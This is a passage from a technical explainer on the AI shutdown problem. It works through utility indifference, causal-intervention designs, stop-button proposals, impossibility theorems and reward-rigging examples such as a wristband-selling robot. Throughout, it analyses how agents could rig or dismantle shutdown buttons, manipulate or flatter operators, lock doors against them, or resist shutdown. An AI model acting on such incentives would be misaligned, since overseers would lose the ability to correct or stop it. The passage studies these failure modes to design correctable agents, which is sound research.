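The last quantity is E(U_N | do(no press), a), which completes the proof. The do-operator removes the button's function from the sub-model, so an action that alters only this function cannot change the total. If rigging the button reduced utility by even 0.1, the agent would score 4.9 for doing so and would leave the button alone. The proof assumes that the agent's causal model is correct.

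The same notation shows how much an agent can gain under the other corrections. With the interventional correction, its total exceeds E[N₀ ; a] by

P(no press ; a) · (E[N₀ | no press ; a] − E[N₀ ; a]).

This is the covariance between N₀ and the absence of a press, which measures how closely good outcomes and an unpressed button go together. It is 2.5 in the example. With the conditional correction, the excess is the covariance divided by the probability of no press, which gives 5. The division matters most when the agent arranges for a press in nearly every case.

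An agent is offered a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000, and it can rig the button to go off if the ticket loses. It will pay up to 1,000 for the ticket with the conditional correction, up to 1.999 with the interventional correction, and up to 1, the ticket's expected value, with the single-case correction. The interventional correction therefore prevents the most extreme gambles but still gives the agent an incentive to overpay.

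The single-case correction also requires less knowledge than its name suggests. If f is an average over all presses that follow a given action, the identity from the previous section supplies it:

E[N₀ | press ; a] = (E[N₀ ; a] − P(no press ; a) · E[U_N | no press ; a]) / P(press ; a).

For "rig" this is (5 − 0.5 · 10) / 0.5 = 0, as before, and the agent can compute it without using any of the model's functions. Computing a separate credit for each case, based on everything the agent has observed about it, may well require the functions. The agent would still rank first actions the same way, because the separate credits average out to the same total.

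Armstrong's original formula needs no causal model to avoid managing the news. It compares only worlds with the same history up to X. If a rigged button has sent the signal because the work went badly, that history includes the bad work. The rare worlds in which the signal gets lost then show what would have happened without a shutdown, as the untreated group does in a randomised trial. *Indifference utility functions*, a later note on the technique, builds this into the compensation by conditioning the lost utility on a press that occurred but failed to take effect. In the example, this also gives 5 for both actions.

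The comparison depends on X being random, so the agent must not be able to influence X. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant, and partly because the formula may divide zero by zero if the AI discovers that X cannot be 0. Even with a perfect X, the agent plans as if the signal were sure to fail. It would accept a bet that gains it 1 if the signal fails and loses it 1,000 if the signal gets through. Soares and colleagues note this willingness to take bad gambles.

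### The exchange on LessWrong

The single-case repair has a precedent in the comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), the forum post in which Nate Soares, posting as So8res, announced the *Corrigibility* paper. ("FAI" is short for "friendly AI".) A commenter called Karl proposed crediting the agent after a press with the highest value U_N could still have reached, given the same first action and observation. Another commenter, lackofcheese, explained the underlying principle that the agent should be indifferent to whether a given event counts as a press, not to whether the event happens.

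Suppose the observation in the leave-or-rig example includes how the work is going. If the press is rigged, the observation then shows that the work has gone badly, and the highest value U_N could reach from there is 0. Karl's credit is therefore also 0, and both actions score 5.

So8res welcomed the idea and rewrote it with the do-operator. In his version the agent receives U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] after a press, and U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] otherwise. The extra term without a press gives the agent a reason to prepare for one, which later designs develop. lackofcheese called this a more elegant presentation. But So8res later specified that the agent computes these expectations from its model of the world as it was before the observation. These are interventional expectations, so his version gives "leave" a score of 5 and "rig" a score of 7.5. The rewrite dropped the abduction step, which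 had removed the agent's incentive to manage the news. So8res had warned that the formula probably had unnoticed undesirable properties.

Armstrong found a different problem in the same thread. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 back if no press occurs. The deal loses the agent a unit, because the press will occur. But the agent accepts, because the correction term credits it with the −1 + 2 = 1 it would have received without a press. So8res agreed that this works as a form of blackmail.

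The single-case correction has the same weakness, as the proof shows. The agent ranks its actions by their results in a sub-model where no press ever occurs, so any promise conditional on there being no press looks certain to be kept. It matters where in the causal chain one intervenes. If the agent instead imagines that the programmers did press but that the press did not count, it is no longer tempted by deals that depend on their physical action, but it is still tempted by deals that depend on whether the press counts. So8res considered having the agent act as if nothing else in the world could depend on whether the press counts, but called this "horribly hacky".

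### No reason to keep the button working

Even a perfect correction term gives the agent no reason to keep its button working. The final formula, E(U_N | do(no press), a), does not contain U_S, so nothing that happens after a press affects the agent's choice of first action.

Suppose an agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra effort and lowers U_N from 10 to 9.99. If the machines ignore the button, a press leads to a disaster with U_S = −1,000, and if they obey, U_S is 0. With software that ignores the button, the correction after a press is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent's utility is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. With software that obeys it, the correction and the utility are both 9.99. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, and would do so however bad the disaster was. Soares and colleagues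 prove this for their own formula. They think this problem is harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for the effects of a press is central to the technique.

The Arbital article *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the agent's compensation. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has no reason to keep its shutdown function. If the agent ignores future changes in the compensation, it will disagree with its own later choices.

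*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an AI may also gain slightly from taking its button apart and using the physical or computational resources for something else. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version averts the failure to preserve shutdown, but Armstrong is less optimistic. He writes that his indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button's setup and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers must combine indifference with more active measures. The formula supports his view, since it cancels the expected value of a shutdown in the same way.

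*Human Control* proves that utility indifference can benefit the user, but only under strong conditions. For example, whatever the agent does at its first decision, it and any subagents it has built must still be able to obey at its second. This condition excludes the heavy machinery problem by assumption.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is more optimistic about part of the problem. It attributes the negative result of 2015 partly to the model of the agent, whose utility function sits outside the world and cannot be altered. The paper puts the function inside the world and computes the correction from the state the agent has actually reached when the button is pressed. In its simulations, a factory agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the button is pressed, each petrol car counts −2. The agent can also spend time lobbying people to press the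 button earlier or later. The correction eliminated this lobbying, which otherwise occurred at every lobbying strength tested.

The corrected agent also has an incentive to protect its shutdown utility from changes that would make it act differently after a button press. Roughly, the correction subtracts what an agent with the original shutdown utility would earn after the press. A successor with an altered shutdown utility would earn less, and nothing would compensate for the loss. A large enough bribe can overcome this incentive. In one simulation, the agent refused a bribe of 4 petrol cars to give up its correction term but accepted 6, and then lobbied to delay the press.

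The protection does not cover the physical button. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut production in that step by 1%, was indifferent when doing so had no effect on production, and pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. The paper's remedy is to build the agent and the button so that tampering always uses up substantial resources.

A designer could instead add a direct reward for keeping the shutdown system in working order, but would have to choose its size. Soares and colleagues warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs", because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

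## Agents that plan as if the button were set from outside

With a perfect correction term, an agent ranks its first actions by their value if nobody presses the button. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong, has objected that such designs can amount to assigning zero probability to a press. An agent that plans this way has no use for its button and will tend to remove it from its own design. The agent that wrote software for heavy machinery removed its button to save 0.01 units of utility.

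A designer could instead fix the probability of a press at some number above zero. Yudkowsky objected to this too, in an online exchange with Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in a deliberately inaccurate model. Suppose the agent treats a press as 10% likely whatever it does, and uses conditional probabilities for everything else. It can again manage the news by committing to get the button pressed if the laws of nature rule out perpetual motion. Perpetual motion is then possible in every case without a press, so the agent plans as if it had a nearly 90% chance of a perpetual motion machine.

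Several designs keep the fixed probabilities but replace conditioning with the do-operator. The agent picks the policy π, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, with the highest value of

score(π) = w₀ · E(U₀ | do(B = 0), π) + w₁ · E(U₁ | do(B = 1), π).

Here B = 1 means the button is pressed. U₀ is the normal utility U_N, meant for when the button is unpressed, and U₁ is the shutdown utility U_S, meant for when it is pressed. The weights w₀ and w₁ are constants that sum to 1.

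Each sub-model holds the button constant and leaves the laws of nature and all coin tosses at their ordinary probabilities, so the agent gains nothing by making the button depend on them. In the leave-or-rig example, both actions score 5w₀. But the agent now takes a possible press into account when it plans. Software that ignores the button scores 10w₀ − 1,000w₁, and software that obeys it scores 9.99w₀, so the agent makes the machines obey when w₁ exceeds about 1 in 100,000.

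### Causal indifference

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt give one such design a precise form in *Human Control*, under the name of causal indifference. They credit the idea to Jessica Taylor, whose 2016 post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* also criticises it. The intervention is on the human's request for shutdown, and the agent maximises

E(U_N | do(no request), π) + E(U_S | do(request), π),

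where U_S is 0 if the agent and all its subagents shut down and −k if they do not. The number k is a large penalty.

The model is a structural causal model in which the agent's decisions have no functions until a policy supplies them. Its diagram, called a causal influence diagram, has extra nodes for decisions and utility. The interventions cut the path from the agent's first decision to the request but leave intact the path from the request to the second decision and on to shutdown.

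Carey and Everitt judge designs by a standard they call shutdown instructability, which combines obedience, vigilance and caution. An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down under do(request). The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue, given what they can see. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human's expected utility at zero or above. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable to a hospital, for example, because even a vigilant human would not then switch it off.

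An agent that meets the whole standard never leaves the human with negative expected utility. When shutdown is better, the human asks for it and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution requires the expected utility of always shutting down to be at least zero.

Causal indifference makes the agent obey by setting a large enough penalty, k, for disobedience. Suppose the expected normal utility always lies between −10 and 10, and any policy that disobeys at all does so in at least 1 of 100 cases under do(request). With k = 3,000, a disobedient policy scores at most 10 − 30 = −20, while an obedient one scores at least −10. This argument requires only that some obedient policy exists, whereas utility indifference needed the stronger condition that the agent can still obey no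 matter what it did earlier. A causally indifferent agent avoids building subagents that nobody can stop, because it would lose k in the sub-model with a request.

The result does not establish vigilance or caution, so Carey and Everitt have to assume both. In their counterexample, the human wants shutdown with probability one half, and manipulating the human raises the agent's reward slightly. Once manipulated, the human may not ask for shutdown even when they want it. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever they say. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

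The do-operator explains this failure. Suppose a chatbot maximises the time people spend talking to it, and flattery lengthens conversations but also clouds people's judgement about when to stop. The do-operator fixes the shutdown request in both sub-models, so the agent loses nothing by clouding their judgement but still gains from the longer conversations. It has no reason to flatter people *in order to* avoid shutdown, but it will flatter them for any other small advantage.

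Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. By construction, it returns a policy that meets these constraints if one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and hope that approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, will come close enough.

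### Intervening on what people want

The LessWrong post *Stop button* places the intervention earlier in the causal chain, on whether a human tries to press the button. A later post on the same idea, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, describes it as an intervention on whether humans want to stop the AI. Written with the do-operator, the agent maximises

E(Z | do(people want to stop it)) + E(V | do(nobody wants to stop it)),

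where Z is 1 if somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise, and V is the agent's ordinary utility.

If the agent disabled the button, it would lose the first term and add almost nothing to the second, because when nobody wants to stop the agent, only an accident could trigger the button. The agent also has a reason to find out what people want, since it has to behave differently in the two cases to do well in both. It gains nothing by changing what they want, because the interventions have already fixed that. According to the later post, the aim is to reward the agent for a causal connection between people's wishes and the outcome, rather than for the outcome alone.

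### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, also on LessWrong, intervenes on the button and uses no weights. The agent contains two subagents, one maximising E(U_N | do(unpressed), observations) and the other E(U_S | do(pressed), observations). The agent acts once before the button's state is settled and once after. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

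The first subagent plans as if the button were certain to stay unpressed, and the second as if it were certain to be pressed. Both therefore welcome a deal that gives full control of the second step to whichever of them turns out to be right. The agent then follows U_S alone if the button is pressed and U_N alone if it isn't. At the first step, an action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, so the shutdown subagent will veto building a machine that pursues U_N and resists shutdown. Neither subagent sees any way to influence the button, though this is the least certain claim, since bets with outsiders who use an ordinary causal model might bring back the incentive to influence it. If people can press the button at any time, the design needs one subagent for each possible time of the first press and one for no press.

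A commenter argued that the subagents could still agree to manipulate the button. They would have a reason to do so if they used conditional expectations, but the do-operator removes it. Suppose it is equally likely that somebody presses the button, that nobody does, or that the agent gains control of it. The last situation is worth 6 to the first subagent (U_N) and −6 to the second (U_S), and the others are worth 0 to both. If the agent leaves the button unpressed whenever it controls it, E(U_N | unpressed) is (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and E(U_S | pressed) is 0. If it presses the button instead, they are 0 and −3, so both subagents favor leaving it unpressed. With the do-operator, each situation keeps its probability of 1/3, and the expectations are 2 and −2 whatever the agent plans to do with the button, so the subagents gain nothing by manipulating it. The reply in the thread also explains that nothing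 causes the button's state in the model on which either subagent acts.

The vetoes cause other problems. If doing nothing is the default and also the best outcome by U_S, the shutdown subagent will veto everything else. Each subagent can threaten to block every action unless it gets a bigger share, and one commenter expected them to try to murder each other before the button's state was settled. Another described an investment that takes 1 unit now and returns 10 at every later step, which is a pure loss to a subagent that is certain of shutdown at the second step. The reply was that U_S need not count those units. That seems right, but much of the design's usefulness then depends on a shutdown utility that nobody has yet written down.

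### Real presses have causes

An intervention on a variable gives the agent a reason to protect the causal steps between that variable and the shutdown, but not anything that comes before the variable. If the designer intervenes on the button, the agent will maintain the wire from the button to the off-circuit, but it has no reason to protect the people who might press the button. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concedes that its agent would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill the human operators. If the designer intervenes on people's wishes instead, the agent also has a reason to protect their access to the button, but it still has no reason to keep them well informed, as in the counterexample from *Human Control*.

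For the same reason, the agent ignores signs that a press is coming. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the press. It has no strong reason to press the button itself, but it will not avoid stepping on a button left on the floor. A better agent would take the approaching hand as evidence that it is doing something wrong and start to wind down safely.

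Taylor attributes such problems to the agent's odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. In the sub-model with do(unpressed), people who want to stop the agent push the button, but it does not go down. They may then try other means, such as bombs, so the agent has a reason to prepare for that. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

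So8res raised a more basic objection to the stop-button design. The agent's utility refers to people's wishes as set by an outside intervention, but in the real world people want to stop an agent because of what it has done. In his scenario, the agent starts killing everyone, people reach for the button, and the agent locks the doors. It reasons that their wish to stop it has ordinary causes, and that its instructions concern only wishes set by an intervention.

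The reply was that an intervention changes nothing if it sets people's wishes to what they already are, which is the consistency rule again. If the agent learns its policy from simulated cases, these include some where it has behaved badly, people have good reason to stop it, and the intervention makes them want to. A policy of locking the doors would do badly in those cases. So8res answered that a capable system may learn general habits, such as working out what is really going on, and apply them outside its training. It might then notice that no intervention ever occurs in the real world.

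Both sides are partly right, because they have different agents in mind. An agent that uses the formula once to choose its policy, and then follows that policy, will obey real presses. In the version that intervenes on the button, this agent sees a pressed button only in the sub-model with do(B = 1), where U_S applies. That sub-model includes the days on which the programmers were right to press. An agent that treats the intervention as an event it can check for will find that none took place, and the formula then doesn't specify what it should do. The formula can't determine which of the two agents training will produce. The problem gets worse in more ambitious designs, because covering many human wishes instead of one button takes exponentially many interventions, and most of the resulting cases look nothing like the real world.

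### Bets at the wrong odds

Fixed weights also lead the agent to misjudge bets. Suppose, for illustration, that w₁ is 1/2 but the true probability of a press is 1/100, and somebody offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if there is a press and loses 0.5 otherwise. If both utilities count the stakes in full, the agent values the bet at 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Its true expected value is 0.01 · 1 − 0.99 · 0.5 = −0.485, so anyone who knows the true odds can gain at the agent's expense by offering the bet repeatedly.

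A similar objection in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* is that the agent will bet heavily that the button's state is independent of whether a human presses it. The suggested fix was to add a third subagent that uses the ordinary causal model and cares only about making money from the other two. This would pull the agent's odds back towards the truth, but nobody in the thread could say whether it would also bring back the incentive to influence the button.

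A shutdown utility that ignores money would lower the value of the bet above to −0.25, and the agent would decline it. The designer could also set w₁ to 1/100, which would value the bet correctly at first. But the true probability of a press depends on what the agent does. If the weights were updated to match, the score would become an ordinary expected utility, and the agent would again have a reason to change the odds of a press.

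### The courier and the war

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that this conflict is general. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event that the agent should be indifferent to, such as its own shutdown. It has three premises:

1. **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
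2. **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action.
3. **No circular preferences.** The agent never prefers A to B, B to C and so on back to A.

Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist who will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 probability of winning. He charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against that country. The last column, which is not in the original proof, gives the score of an agent that assigns each outcome a fixed weight of 1/2.

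| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | P(Northland wins) | Expected U | Fixed-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| NS: to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SS: to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SN: to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

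NS and NN make a Northland victory equally likely, and NS has the higher expected utility, so by the first premise the agent prefers NS to NN. SS yields 0.1 more than NS whoever wins, so by the second premise the agent prefers SS to NS. The same two arguments with the countries swapped show that it prefers SN to SS and NN to SN. The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. This cycle violates the third premise. A similar case exists for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

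An ordinary expected-utility maximiser violates weak indifference. It prefers NS to SS, accepting a loss of 0.1 to have the courier in the place that makes its bet likely to win. The agent with fixed weights violates sane pure bets. It chooses NN or SS, with an expected utility of 0.1, when it could have had 0.8. Utility indifference violates the same condition more severely, which is why its agent takes such bad gambles.

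A corrigible agent probably shouldn't meet the first premise, sane pure bets. A commenter compares two ways of raising human intelligence: careful studies with people's cooperation, and a virus that also makes everyone love the AI. Neither leads anyone to press the button, and the virus works sooner, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer the virus. The commenter concludes that a solution needs counterfactuals and proposes "causal utility mixing", a weighted sum of the same form as the score above. This doesn't obviously solve the problem. With the button held unpressed in the sub-model, the virus still works sooner and so scores higher on U_N, and it loses only if U_S happens to penalize it.

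### Thornley's trade-offs

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem*. The first, which Thorstad restates, is that an agent with a preference about the button will act on it if six conditions hold. One of these conditions, Better Chances, is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y.

An agent with fixed weights violates Better Chances with respect to the button, because changing the probability of a press doesn't change its score. One could instead treat the weights as the agent's beliefs. The agent then believes that no action changes the probability of a press, so the theorem does not apply. Thornley regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty, and the bad bets show what can go wrong when an agent violates it.

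The Second Theorem makes it hard for a useful agent to have no preference about the button. Its key condition is Completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent that discovers facts prefers more facts to fewer, both in short runs that end in an early shutdown and in long runs. If each run can yield 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it will care whether it gets shut down.

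Under the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more utility it will give up now to cause or prevent a button press later. Suppose an agent is patient enough to give up 1 unit now for 3 later, so that it prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, where the numbers are its utilities at two successive steps. If it also prefers ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩ and is willing to give up 1 unit now to prevent a press later. If it instead prefers shutdown to continuing, it will give up utility now to cause a press later.

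Each way to avoid the theorems' conclusions gives up one of their conditions. Thornley notes that agents with a correction term violate Option Set Independence, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available. His own proposal gives up Completeness. In a forum post also titled *The shutdown problem*, he suggests training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths. This lack of preference is a gap rather than indifference, so adding one more fact to the shorter run does not create a preference. Such an agent can keep accurate beliefs about the button, whereas the designs with fixed weights cannot use such beliefs in their planning.

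Thorstad instead changes the problem so that an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances but may encourage them. Encouraging them could be desirable if the agent's own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### Nayebi's five utility terms

A designer could also drop the condition that the agent is indifferent to tampering as such, and make it dislike tampering instead. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident they had trained an agent to dislike tampering generally and strongly enough. Nayebi took this route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), using five separate utility terms and trying to bound the risk mathematically. The terms reward the agent, in order of priority, for waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights are far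 enough apart that the safety terms always outweigh the task.

Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first term from +1 to −1, which lowers the agent's score by 20. Waiting already gives it the maximum for access to the switch, so it could gain at most 12 by telling the truth instead of lying, 5 by avoiding side effects and 2 on the task. These gains add up to only 19, so the agent always waits. The design doesn't intervene on the button or use a false probability, so the agent can value bets correctly, but a human must approve every action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the complementary problem of when to apply oversight if there is not enough for everything.

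Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning the terms or in planning cause only a small risk of failure in a single round. With the weights above and a penalty of 0.5 for the mildest side effect that counts, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 times the total error. To show that humans benefit on average, he adds the assumptions of vigilance and caution from *Human Control*.

The extension to many rounds, which also covers subagents, is much weaker. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the importance of each round relative to the one before, and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest value the task can have. The margin for side effects is smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than M/4 because the three weights above it are larger. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ below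 1/9. An agent this impatient would hardly be useful, which is consistent with Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown. The bound on failure also contains the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds, counted from t = 0. With γ below 1/9, this sum exceeds 9⁹, about 387 million, for ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), any goal can be converted into one that leads the agent to shut down on request without preventing or causing the button press, and an extension covers new agents that the agent creates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

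## Making rewards depend on events the agent cannot rig

The designs with fixed weights hold the button constant in the agent's planning, whatever happens to the real button. A designer can instead leave the agent's world model unchanged and make the reward depend on a different event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways of doing this and applies them all to a robot that hands out wristbands.

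### The wristband robot

The robot works at a concert venue where half the customers are adults and half are too young to drink. It can see whether a customer looks like an adult, and appearance is accurate for two customers in three. At the door, it can give the customer a wristband, refuse to give one, or ask for ID, which guarantees the right decision but reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks the ID of one customer in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later, the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to somebody without one.

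Each job's reward is sensible on its own. At the door, the robot does best to judge customers by their looks. It is wrong about one customer in three, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the fines average 1/300 per customer. At the bar, the robot does best to serve exactly the people with wristbands.

The two rewards create a bad incentive when one robot collects both. If it hands out wristbands based on looks, half the customers end up with one, and the robot earns 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per customer, or about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband, the human takes one back from 1 customer in 200, and the robot earns 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. It will therefore give wristbands to teenagers so that it can sell them drinks.

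Like the shutdown button discussed earlier, the wristband determines which of two rewards applies, and the robot can tamper with it.

### Events with fixed odds

Armstrong and O'Rourke define events in terms of histories, which are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. The indicator variable I_X of an event X assigns each complete history the probability that X happened given that history. For "the customer has a wristband", this probability is always 0 or 1, because the robot can see wristbands. For a hidden fact, such as the customer's age, it can lie between 0 and 1.

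An event is unriggable if, from any point in any history, the expected value of I_X is the same for every policy the agent might follow, and riggable otherwise. The wristband is riggable because the probability that a customer ends up with one is 1/200 if the robot refuses everybody, 1/2 if it judges by appearance, and 199/200 if it refuses nobody.

A compound reward uses indicator variables as weights:

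R = I_X · R₁ + (1 − I_X) · R₀.

A compound reward gives the agent R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it does not. The bar reward is compound, with R₁ worth +1 per drink and R₀ worth −1. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow only unriggable events in a compound reward, which rules out the wristband.

The leave-or-rig example shows that following the rule is not always enough. A press occurs half the time whether the agent leaves the button alone or rigs it to go off when the work goes badly, so the press meets the definition of an unriggable event. Suppose a compound reward gives U_N without a press and 0 after one. The agent then gets 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 on average by leaving the button alone and 0.5 · 10 = 5 by rigging it. It gains by choosing which cases the press falls on, even though it can't change how often a press occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a stronger property, being uninfluenceable, that rules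 this out. Roughly, an agent can learn about an uninfluenceable event but can't affect it.

### What an ID check would have shown

The policy counterfactual replaces an event X that the agent can rig with an event Y: that X would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. The robot's default policy is to ask everyone for ID. The bar reward then depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband under that policy, not on whether the customer actually has one.

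The indicator variable of Y is

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀),

where h is the history, π₀ is the default policy and s runs over the possible starting states, which here are "adult" and "too young". The formula follows Pearl's three steps. Inferring the starting state from the history is abduction, putting π₀ in place of what the robot actually did is action, and running the model forward from s is prediction. An ID check always gets an adult a wristband and never gets a teenager one, so I_Y(h) is simply the probability that the customer is an adult.

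The robot can learn more about this probability, but it cannot raise or lower its average. A customer who looks like an adult has a 2/3 chance of being one. If the robot gives this customer a wristband, a human takes it away 1 time in 300. The probability falls to 0 if that happens and rises to 200/299 if it doesn't, so the average is 299/300 · 200/299 = 2/3. If the robot asks for ID, the probability becomes 1 with chance 2/3 and 0 with chance 1/3, which also averages 2/3.

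Extra wristbands therefore earn nothing at the bar and still lead to fines. If the robot serves whoever it thinks is probably an adult, going by looks earns 50/300 per customer, while giving everyone a wristband earns 49/300.

The formula follows Pearl's method except that it updates only the starting state and draws all later chance events afresh. Suppose the default policy were to go by looks, and the robot has seen the ID of an adult who looks young. Pearl's method would keep the young face fixed, so this customer would have got a wristband with probability 0.01, and only through a human check. The formula draws the face again, which gives a probability of 0.67. A designer could avoid this by making the face part of the starting state, but then two models that fit the same data would lead to different rewards. The problem does not arise if the default policy is always to ask for ID, because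 looks then make no difference to the result.

The default policy can perform poorly. A robot that asked for ID at every step would lose 1 per customer on average. But the policy has to make X carry the information the designer cares about. If the default were to give everyone a wristband, a teenager would have kept theirs with probability 0.99, so the robot would expect to earn 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 by serving a drink to somebody it knew was too young.

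Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the policy counterfactual doesn't help if people want to use X to control the agent in the real world. Suppose a robot's reward depends on whether its programmers would have pressed the shutdown button if it had stood still. The robot drives towards a bystander, and the programmers press the button. They would not have pressed it if the robot had stood still, so according to its reward the robot should carry on. The default policy removes both the robot's influence on the button and the programmers' ability to react to what the robot does.

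### Rewarding only what happens to checked customers

The causal counterfactual still bases the reward on what actually happens, using two rare events that the agent can neither influence nor distinguish from ordinary cases. For the wristband robot, Y₁ is "a human checked this customer, who is an adult", and Y₀ is "a human checked this customer, who is too young". A drink now earns I_Y₁ − I_Y₀, and the fines and the cost of asking for ID stay the same.

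When a human checks a customer, that customer's wristband depends only on their ID, whatever the robot did at the door. One customer in 200 is an adult whom a human checks, so a robot that serves everyone with a wristband expects to earn 1/200 per customer at the bar, however many wristbands it hands out. Its best choice at the door therefore depends only on the fines. Judging customers by their looks earns 1/200 − 1/300 = 1/600 per customer, while giving everyone a wristband earns 1/200 − 1/200 = 0.

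| What the bar reward depends on | Go by looks | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a wristband | 149/300 | 297/300 |
| Having had one if the robot always asked for ID | 50/300 | 49/300 |
| What a human check finds | 1/600 | 0 |

At the bar, the robot still obeys the wristband. If a customer looked like an adult, got a wristband and still has it, the probability that the customer is an adult whom a human checked is 1/100 · 200/299 = 2/299. The probability that the customer is a teenager whom a human checked is 0, because the human would have removed the wristband. The robot can therefore only gain reward by serving this customer, and can only lose reward by serving one without a wristband.

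This works because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. If the humans stamped the hand of every customer they checked, the robot would know that the other 99 in 100 did not affect its reward, and it would have no reason to treat them properly.

The general definition has four conditions. Y₁ and Y₀ must be unriggable, and at every point at least one of them must still be possible. The probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability that any policy could give to X, and the probability of Y₀ must never exceed the lowest probability that any policy could give to X not happening. Y₁ must also be independent of the reward R₁, and Y₀ of R₀. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this reward maximises R₁ once X is certain, and R₀ once X is impossible. If X is certain, Y₀ can no longer happen, so only I_Y₁ · R₁ remains. By independence, its expected value is the expected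 value of R₁ times a constant the agent can't change.

The independence condition is harder to meet than it seems. In the example, it holds once the robot has seen whether the customer has a wristband, which is when the theorem applies, but not at the door. A robot that goes by looks and then serves people with wristbands will serve every adult whom a human checks, but only half of all customers, so being a checked adult and getting a drink are correlated. The proof that the robot behaves well at the door nevertheless assumes independence there. Direct calculation confirms the conclusion (1/600 against 0), but a designer with a more complicated task could not rely on that step of the proof.

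A human check physically carries out the kind of intervention that the do-operator makes in a model. It cuts the robot's influence on the wristband and makes the wristband depend on the ID instead, so it is a conditional intervention like the perfect sensor described earlier. The do-operator applies this change hypothetically to every case, while the causal counterfactual uses only the one case in a hundred where the check actually happens. Because chance determines which customers are checked, the averages agree, as they do in a randomised trial.

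### Quantum triggers and dice

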